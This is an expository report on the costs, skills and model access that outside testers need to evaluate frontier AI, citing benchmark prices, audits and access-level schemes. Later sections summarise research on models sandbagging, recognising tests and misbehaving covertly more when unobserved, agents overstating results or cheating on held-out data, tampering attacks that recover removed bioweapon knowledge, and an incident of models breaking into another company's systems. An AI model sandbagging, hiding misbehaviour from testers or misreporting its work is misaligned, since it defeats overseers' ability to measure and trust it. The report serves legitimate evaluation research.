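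The study finds that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes a person, or somewhat more slowly. It estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. These statements are only roughly consistent, because if tokens grow in proportion to time, a 40-hour task reaches a billion tokens only if an hour-long one takes 25 million. The figures are best treated as orders of magnitude. The institute has so far checked the relationship only for hacking and software tasks. At the same average price, a billion tokens would cost about $2,000, for one attempt at one task.

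More computing power does not always raise scores. In AISI's tests, every model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, stopped rising within the model's usual computing budget. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons. AISI raised the limit on a whole run, whereas Kapoor and colleagues made the model think longer. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Hacking, one of the main dangers testers look for, is such a case.

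### What benchmarks cost in practice

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. This is much cheaper than the example above, mainly because the runs were short, averaging about 115,000 tokens. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later used a larger set of HAL's records and counted about $46,000 for 242 complete passes through a benchmark. It put the median cost at about $800 for testing one agent on all eight of the HAL benchmarks it priced.

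The table gives costs for one pass with one agent. The SWE-bench Multimodal figure comes from *EarlyEval* (2026), which reports the cost of the most expensive of three frontier models. The other figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
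| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search and reasoning | $8 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes software problems that involve images | Over $2,200 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The cost of running the same benchmark varies widely because models differ in price and scaffolds differ in how many tokens they use. Higher spending often doesn't improve results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another cost $171 and succeeded on 42%. A tester who is good at choosing scaffolds can therefore work with a much smaller budget.

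The last two benchmarks in the table are also expensive because testers have to pay for chips to run the agent's code, as well as for tokens. In MLE-bench, the agent gets a chip for 24 hours in each competition to train its own models, which adds up to 1,800 chip-hours. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench that skips running the code, because many groups could not afford the full one.

All these prices are for one run, which is rarely enough. The Hugging Face article estimates that eight runs would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. On a customer-service benchmark it cites, an agent's score could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Someone testing for dangerous abilities would care more about whether a model succeeds at least once in eight attempts, but measuring that also takes eight runs.

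Small tests also have wide margins of error. With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the 95% margin on one agent's score is about 14 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined the agents that gave the best accuracy for their price on seven benchmarks, moving step by step from the cheapest to the most accurate. In 27 of the 35 steps, the evidence was too weak to establish that the more expensive agent was actually more accurate.

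Researchers can shrink benchmarks of simple questions to cut the computing power by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. The best reduction for agent benchmarks is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for benchmarks in which the agent trains models. *EarlyEval* saves tokens by predicting the outcome of a run before it ends.

These methods are better suited to developers comparing products than to safety testers. A small sample can preserve a ranking and still miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. Stopping a run early can also miss dangerous behaviour, which an agent may try only after its ordinary attempts have failed.

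### The cost of building a harder test

Once models outgrow existing tests, building harder ones adds to the expense of running them. Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

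A benchmark with only ten such vulnerabilities would cost $500,000 to $1 million before anyone ran it, far more than any evaluation in the table above. It would also soon become less useful, because owners patch their software once they learn of a flaw. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead. That would be cheaper but would mean testing a possibly dangerous model on other people's systems.

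Before release, testers can use a model only as fast as the developer's rate limit on their shared connection allows. Even a tester with a large budget cannot simply buy more access, because an unreleased model has no list price.

### Outsiders' budgets and the developers' own

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). At these rates, the median researcher's use matches the cost of a PaperBench evaluation in four days and that of the whole HAL study in 17. A heavy user's matches the cost of the HAL study in less than two days.

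These researchers use AI for many kinds of work besides safety testing, so the figures don't measure OpenAI's testing budget. List prices also overstate what this use costs OpenAI, which runs the models itself. Outsiders usually have to pay the list price, so the same testing costs them more. The difference is probably growing. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the value of this use had recently been doubling about once a month.

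Academics have far less computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that only about one in ten had access to H100s, then Nvidia's leading chip. They also showed that academics can do more with modest hardware than people assume. With careful settings, four chips could train Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, in 18 days, although its makers had used 64 chips for three days. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first table needs about 3,500 times as many operations, so training it on those four chips at the same speed would take more than 170 years.

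Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that this gap weakens outside scrutiny as well as academic research. They found that purely academic teams had become less common in the fields that use the most computing power, especially in work on large general-purpose models. They were mainly concerned with training, but the Hugging Face article extends the argument to testing. It says that a laboratory able to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model may no longer be able to afford the benchmarks that researchers take seriously.

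The article also states that academics, government institutes and journalists all run out of money before they reach any technical limit. That is plausible for a university group or a newspaper, but the UK institute ran hacking tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens, so at least one outsider can pay for large tests. In 2026 that institute had trouble getting models before release, a problem that a larger computing budget would not have solved.

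### Whether the barrier is falling

Cheaper models, credits from developers and public computing programmes could make computing power less of an obstacle, and each helps with a different part of the problem.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* estimates that the price of a given level of ability has fallen about 40-fold a year. This helps anyone studying last year's abilities. At that rate, a $40,000 study would cost about $1,000 if the testers waited a year and used new models that were only as good as the old ones.

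But safety testers mostly want to examine the newest models, whose prices have fallen much more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues paid $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*, and Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40 in November. The price of a leading Anthropic model roughly halved in those 14 months. Even at the lower price, each attempt costs more than ten times as much if testers raise their limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, as AISI's results suggest they should.

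A developer's credits pay only for running its own models, so a researcher who wants to compare companies' models has to apply to each company. The credits don't cover chips for training or the price of an unpublished vulnerability. OpenAI's programme for researchers has offered them up to $1,000 each, which is plenty for a study with short questions but would pay for only 102 of the 1,020 agent runs in the cached example.

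Public programmes provide chips, which are most useful for the work that credits support least. In January 2024 the United States National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on supercomputers and cloud services. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If the whole machine were used for nothing else, and its chips were as fast as the one assumed above, it could train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 33 days. No single research group will get the whole machine for a month, but one could easily get the 16 chips that ordinary fine-tuning needs. However, outside researchers cannot load GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 onto a public supercomputer, because the models' parameters are secret. Public machines therefore help mainly with open-weight models.

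Sharing evaluation materials and results could also save money. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) recommended that developers publish the code and data behind their evaluations, so that third parties could repeat them at lower cost. At the time, only three of 14 major developers ran evaluations of intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. The Hugging Face article similarly recommends that testers publish complete records of their runs, because several groups often pay for the same test of the same model. Shared records save nothing on a new model, because none exist for it yet. Publishing hard tasks also lets developers train on them, deliberately or not. Sharing is therefore probably most useful for checking results after release.

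Testers who rely on a developer's credits give up some independence. The developer decides who gets credits, how many and for how long. It can refuse a researcher whose last paper embarrassed it and need not give a reason, and researchers who know this may choose less critical questions. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but has accepted free access and computing credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all follow from testers' reliance on companies' goodwill.

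After release, a tester can avoid this dependence by paying for its own computing power. An evaluation the size of METR's costs $10,000 to $44,000, so covering the eight launches Anthropic made between May and November 2026 would have cost $80,000 to $352,000. A foundation or a government could easily pay that, but most university groups could not. Before release, the developer supplies both access and computing power, so outside funding makes the tester independent only if the developer also agrees to raise the rate limit.

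## The skills needed to test and adapt models

Weidinger and colleagues mention one kind of expertise, the technical skill to train or adapt a model. Testing draws on several other kinds, and someone with one kind may lack the others. A virologist, for example, may be able to tell that a model's laboratory advice would work without knowing how to load the model onto a chip. The skill threshold, the least expertise an outsider needs, therefore depends on the assessment.

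### Five kinds of skill

| Skill | What it lets a tester do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | Fine-tune a model, run it on many chips, repair crashed runs | A botched training run looks like a safe model |
| Elicitation | Find the prompts, tools and scaffolds that get the most out of a model | The tester underestimates the model |
| Statistics and experimental design | Choose the number of runs and the comparison | The conclusion goes beyond the data |
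| Subject expertise | Judge whether an answer is correct and how much harm it could do | Fluent nonsense counts as dangerous, or a real danger passes for nonsense |
| Auditing of organisations | Interview staff, trace decisions through records, compare practice with a standard | Nobody challenges the company's account |

A red-teamer who looks for jailbreaks mostly needs skill in elicitation and may not have to write any code. A test of dangerous abilities needs engineering, elicitation and statistics, and usually a subject expert to write the tasks and mark the answers. Subject expertise matters for ordinary requests too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the right dose of a drug. The user means no harm, but a wrong answer could cause some, and a tester without medical knowledge can't judge whether the answer is correct.

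Experimental design is easy to overlook because a benchmark always produces a number. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any safety evaluation what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In her example from biology, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production, though the cells might be breaking it down faster. Similarly, a high score on a virology exam shows that a model knows virology, but somebody with laboratory experience has to judge how much that knowledge would help an attacker make a weapon.

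OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of subject experts who tried their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request, harmful or not. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This takes no machine learning skill. But an expert's guess about a novice is weaker evidence than watching novices try, since experts tend to forget which steps beginners get stuck on.

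One assessment can need most of these skills. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR conducted a staff interview, reviewed benchmark scores and ran a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Setting up the contest required engineering skill, and getting useful answers from the interview may have required interviewing skill that a good engineer lacks.

### Adapting a model and auditing a company

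Someone who can adapt a model may still be unable to audit the company that built it. Suppose a developer claims it tested whether the released version of a model could help someone make bioweapons. The auditor must find out which checkpoint the developer tested, whether the tests ended before the decision to launch, and whether anyone overruled the result. Skill at fine-tuning is of little use for this, but the auditor needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a poor answer, such as an engineer calling a test thorough when it had a very low token limit.

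METR has plenty of people who can run models and elicit their capabilities, but it has not regarded that work as auditing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* rejects the idea that METR had audited GPT-4 or Claude, and describes its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations. UK AISI has judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, so even a very skilled auditor could not honestly do so.

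Auditors also depend on conversation more than testers do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and needs access to staff above all. He exaggerates, since software can now search a million documents, but somebody still has to know what to search for. Asking the right questions can help a lot. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

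The 2021 premise about technical skill therefore applies fully to adapting a model and only partly to auditing the company that built it.

### The gpt-oss review

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could fine-tune them to reach High capability in biology or hacking, a danger level in the company's safety framework. Its staff tried to do this themselves, a method called adversarial fine-tuning, and then invited outside assessors to review the work rather than repeat it. OpenAI explains that experiments on this scale take infrastructure and expertise that are not commonly available outside the major laboratories.

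This is close to the 2021 premise, and it is plausible even though a single fine-tuning run can be cheap. To estimate the worst case, a team has to make many attempts, build exercises that train the model in the dangerous skill, and notice when the training has gone wrong. But OpenAI has an interest in outsiders checking its work instead of competing with it, and it gives no figures for the staff or computing power that the experiments took, so outsiders can't tell from its account how high the threshold was.

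The review took several weeks. OpenAI shared records of the test runs and details of the fine-tuning method, and the assessors returned structured recommendations, some of which changed the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest, so this is one of the few cases in which an outsider's advice has a documented effect.

A review like this can show whether the method could have answered the question and whether the results support the conclusion. A reviewer might notice, for instance, that OpenAI stopped training while the model's scores were still rising, or that it never gave the model a tool that any real attacker would use.

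But reviewers work from the records they receive, so they can't be sure that the records are complete or that what the code did matched its description. They also can't establish that a different team would have failed where OpenAI failed. OpenAI's best attempt is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, and a reviewer's suggestion can raise that bound only if OpenAI carries it out. An independent team with its own methods would test the conclusion much more rigorously.

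Such a team can try adversarial fine-tuning on an open-weight model after release without asking permission, but if it succeeds, the developer can no longer recall the model. Outsiders may never be able to do this with a closed model, so a review may be the most they can do.

### Matching the development team role for role

Chiodo also told Krywko that an audit team must have expertise matching every role on the development team, because a role with no counterpart "can't be audited". If he is right, a credible auditor of a leading AI company would need data specialists, training engineers, security staff and many others, nearly all of whom already work for AI companies.

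Auditors and reviewers in other industries do not need to be able to do all the work they check. A bank's financial auditors sample records, test the bank's controls and bring in specialists, such as actuaries, for items they cannot value themselves. They do not include a trader for every kind of trade. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration include physicians, chemists and statisticians who can reanalyse a company's trial data, but they don't run a second trial. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) also mentions the Pentagon's new scheme for certifying contractors that handle sensitive information. Assessors in that scheme have to understand passwords and access controls, but they don't need to know how to design a missile.

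Auditors in these fields match their expertise to the claims they are checking, so Chiodo's rule seems too strong as a list of jobs to fill. But he may be right that AI needs a closer match than banking does. Accounting rules turn a trader's work into figures that an outsider can check. AI has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so an auditor more often has to judge the development work directly. For example, someone who has never prepared training data could easily fail to ask whether the test questions had leaked into it, and such a leak would make the test scores meaningless.

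Audits also vary in how much government expertise they use. In aviation, public bodies help write the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. The second arrangement needs fewer government experts but just as many experts overall.

### How many people can do the work

METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Business Insider story relayed by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people. Her account is believable because an organisation short of money would be unlikely to offer such high salaries, although a founder who is recruiting has some reason to stress the shortage.

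METR lists 25 technical staff. Applicants may face a coding test, take-home work and a trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers*, which describes base salaries as competitive with those at the top AI laboratories. Anthropic, which recently listed on the stock market according to Newsroom America, can also offer shares, but METR cannot because it is a nonprofit.

People move between evaluators and laboratories in both directions. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years there, partly because, she told TIME, she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's best-known paper, lists in its author notes a contributor at Anthropic who did the work while at METR. Former insiders know where a company's tests are likely to be weak. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at a laboratory has a reason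 to be gentle with it, and one who takes such a job is hard to replace.

Regulators draw on the same small group. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, and also works with the UK institute. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about company governance.

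New laws could increase the demand quickly. A Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. For five developers with one model each, that means five audits and 15 evaluations a year. If each evaluation occupied six people for two months, the evaluations alone would take

15 × 6 × 2 = 180 months of work,

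or 15 people working full time. That is 60% of METR's technical staff, who also have research to do. Meanwhile, Irwin reports that six METR staff were to receive employee-like access under an arrangement announced in October, which is more than a sixth of an organisation of 35. Finding 15 more people is possible in a country the size of the United States, but they would need training first, and the people best able to train them are already busy testing models.

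The early history of large language models suggests that skill can spread outside companies. OpenAI described GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Over the next two years, nearly all the models of similar size came from companies, including DeepMind, Google, Microsoft with Nvidia, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Baidu and Inspur in China. But EleutherAI, a volunteer group, practised on smaller models and in February 2022 released one with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave. Some people outside the large companies could therefore do the engineering, and a lack of chips probably limited them more than a lack of know-how.

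This is limited evidence, because estimates of the staff and money these models took are often uncertain by a factor of ten. Reproducing a model is also much harder than testing or adapting one.

### Who is left out

When few people qualify as testers, those few also decide what to look for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, although the auditors may have been competent to carry out the required audits.

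A coding test is a sensible way to choose people to measure how well an AI agent writes software, but it would exclude most welfare caseworkers, tenants and disabled jobseekers, who may know from experience how automated decisions go wrong. Without them, testers lose ideas about what to test, which statistical skill can't replace. Some tests, such as Abid's test of GPT-3's associations with Muslims, need little technical skill. A community group could supply similar questions and judge the answers, with a statistician's help on sampling.

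Language is a harder problem. Testers who read only English can translate their questions by machine, but they can't judge whether an answer in Hausa contains an insult, or whether a real speaker would have phrased the request that way. Averages can hide what they miss. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1% of requests in English and 10% of requests in another language that accounts for 2% of use. The overall failure rate is

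0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%,

which looks like a small blemish, although speakers of the second language face ten times the risk.

Poorer countries are likely to have the most trouble hiring and keeping people with these skills. They can't match salaries of half a million dollars, and a local specialist who becomes good enough to test leading models has strong reasons to emigrate. Their researchers will mostly test models after release, through the public product. In South Korea, Naver built a large Korean model in 2021, but most countries have no company like that, and their institutions have had fewer chances to learn by doing.

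### Whether AI agents lower the threshold

An outsider who can't program can now ask an AI agent to write the test software, run it and graph the results. How much this reduces the skill needed depends on whether agents can also judge the results.

AI agents can do much of the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of AI credits and extra credits for chips. The agents completed all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission and rejected both attempts, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

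The agents had proposed directions close to the original authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI credits unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two. But a second attempt at one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways.

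Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reached a similar result with a different test. He asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, a problem that inexperienced testers using a model as an assistant are the least able to notice.

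The best evidence on the other side comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who tried to measure judgement separately from engineering. In their setup, the model under test chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. The measure of judgement is

multiplier = computing power the expert needs ÷ computing power the model needs

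for the same score. An expert who takes 20 hours on a chip to reach a score that the model reaches in 10 gives the model a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have therefore improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

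TasteVal's results are compatible with the two failures. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and a numerical score, so the score always showed whether a model's last idea had helped. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the other two studies, which may explain some of the gap. Kirgis and colleagues call their method "shadow evaluations", and a companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says these will be repeated regularly.

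Some safety testing, such as searching for a prompt that breaks a safeguard, has quick feedback and a clear score, so agents should be good at it. Deciding whether a test measures anything dangerous has neither. Newsroom America reports that Kinniment and colleagues got no useful results when they asked models to design evaluations, and that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. People took an average of about 30 hours to design and build each TasteVal task.

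Agents already audit other agents. Jaffe and Sherburn had one based on Opus 5.5 read the records of every run and flag submissions that broke the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking. People confirmed each flag by hand. Using an auditor saves much reading, but checking its flags can't reveal cheating it overlooked. The auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, the model it was based on. That may well be correct, but a different model or a person should check a sample of the unflagged runs before anyone relies on that finding.

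Agents can build auditing tools when experts direct them, as a case from computer security shows. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden VM, a new system that runs programs and proves cryptographically that it ran them correctly. Almost no tools existed for examining it. Over six months the firm's agents built several, which helped to find a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The agents' work also produced 95 proofs that parts of its code were correct.

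A proof checker can verify those proofs mechanically, so the auditors did not have to trust the agents' reasoning, but they still had to choose which properties were worth proving. Less strict checks catch fewer errors. In mid-2025, METR found that an agent's code for real software projects often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Today's agents are much better programmers, but an outsider who can't review their work still can't tell which parts are wrong.

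A less skilled tester may get more from agents as critics than as researchers. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human experts found later. The agents added caveats and carried on with the same research. A biologist with a weak test design could make better use of the same criticism by starting again or finding a statistician.

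## Access to the model, and which limit binds

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A bigger budget or a more skilled team would not have changed these terms, so access is a separate limit from time, computing power and skill. It includes permission to publish as well as the ability to examine the model.

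### Three depths of access

With black-box access, a tester sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. With white-box access, the tester can see and change everything, including the parameters and the activations.

Black-box testers can prove that a model does something dangerous, but they can't try more than a sliver of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

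100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

different prompts of just 20 tokens. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that a black-box tester cannot study a model separately from the filters around it, so a refusal could come from either. Some techniques are out of reach altogether. A tester needs gradients, for example, to calculate which change to a prompt would weaken a refusal most, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

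Researchers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box if the tester only supplies the data, and as white-box if the tester also chooses the loss function, the quantity that training reduces. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model and has its logs and prompts but none of its internals. Readers therefore can't tell what access a tester had if the tester reports only "grey-box access".

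Charnock and colleagues reduce the confusion by listing specific items under three access levels. They match these levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice, and each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including early checkpoints and a version that doesn't refuse; read its raw reasoning; switch off the filters | The system prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how well the safeguards perform | That certain dangers exist; a clean result gives only basic assurance |
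| AL2 | Fine-tune it on the tester's own data, see log-probabilities, change how software picks each token | Tool settings and the methods behind internal tests | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 | See and change activations, see gradients, choose the loss function, test the filters separately | The contents of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts | Probably the most accurate estimate, and whether the developer's own results hold up |

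AL1 is described as "black-box" access, but it includes more than an ordinary customer gets, such as the ability to switch off the filters. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could read the raw reasoning and use a version without the usual safeguards, which is most of the model access in AL1. However, AL1 and AL2 also call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 calls for more. Few documented pre-release windows are that long, so many outside tests are too short to meet AL1, whatever model access they include.

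Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### What testers find with deeper access

Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to recover knowledge that had supposedly been removed from a model. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used eight methods to try to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon. This produced 64 versions, and they added one published by another team. They then attacked the versions in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it or altering its activations.

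The most successful forgetting method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box tester would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score back to 66%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, probably too few to teach the model much new biology.

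The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt on 64 of the 65 versions. As a further check, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a private prompt attack, which fine-tuning matched or beat on 60 versions but fell short of on five. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit. It can also exaggerate the danger of a closed model, which users can't fine-tune unless somebody steals the parameters or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. All 65 versions come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the gap between prompts and fine-tuning could be quite different for a leading model.

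Deeper access helped less when testers had limited time and faced an opposing team. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests (sandbagging), and a second team had to identify which ones. The second team spent up to 160 person-hours with the models' outputs and activations, but could not train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, it classified two correctly, while tossing a coin would average 2.5.

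When the team was allowed to train the models, it found a sandbagging model it had missed, because training on a single correct answer sharply improved that model's score. But training also improved some of the benign models, which made them look like sandbaggers too. The additional 80 hours may explain part of the improvement, and five models are too few to measure a success rate. Training was perhaps a good way to remove sandbagging but a poor way to prove that a model was doing it. Removing it may be enough for someone who only wants to know how dangerous a model is at full strength.

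The case for white-box access has become stronger as models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on its o3 model. When the researchers edited the model's written reasoning to remove remarks about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. To edit the reasoning, they needed permission that ordinary customers don't have.

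Access to a model's written reasoning isn't always enough. Anthropic found unwritten signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized a test in 6.5% of cases, and written signs in 0.8%. An outsider with only the written reasoning would have missed most of them. Apollo Research, which would itself benefit from deeper access, proposes that outside testers get access equivalent to what the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This rule is sensible because nobody has to decide in advance which internals matter, but a company that never examines activations would owe outsiders no access to them.

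White-box access also helps little if an auditor can't interpret the material. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), researchers gave an AI auditor evidence from inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared its reports on 60 cases with reports based on outputs. The auditor mostly cited the readable labels that came with the evidence and made shallow use of the rest. The researchers do not claim that white-box access generally improves audits. Human specialists might do better, but the audit would then need scarce skill as well as deep access.

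### Permission to test and to publish

Outside testers may need permission to publish what they find. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval first. The requirement covers any output of an unreleased model, the tester's own work based on it, and the terms of the contract. "Unreleased" applies to individual snapshots as well as whole models. Findings about an early snapshot may therefore remain confidential after the model launches, because the public never gets that snapshot.

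METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

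This right weakens the evidence even if OpenAI never uses it. If no critical report appears, readers can't tell whether the tester found nothing worrying or the developer stopped publication. They can learn more from a report with visible redactions, because they at least know something is missing.

The dispute continued into late 2026. In September, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators editorial independence. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Over 100 researchers and others had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose what access they had and on what terms. EconoTimes'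 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic let six METR employees into its offices in October but kept the power to require redaction of certain sensitive findings.

Researchers who test a public product need no such contract, but their tests can look like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon sends the same request as someone who wants to make one. A Stanford HAI policy brief, based on a review of seven AI companies' policies and enforcement, notes that a company can restrict the account a researcher depends on. The NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, warned in 2024 that researchers could also face claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or getting around the terms of service.

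Some commenters to the NTIA proposed a safe harbour, a rule that would protect research into AI risks from legal claims. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers protect good-faith research and auditing only when it follows established best practices, and that they avoid leaving a gap in liability. Without such conditions, a criminal could claim to be a researcher. A safe harbour would remove the legal threat, but it wouldn't give researchers log-probabilities or a version of the model without filters, and it would not by itself stop a company from closing their accounts.

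### What developers could lose, and how to protect it

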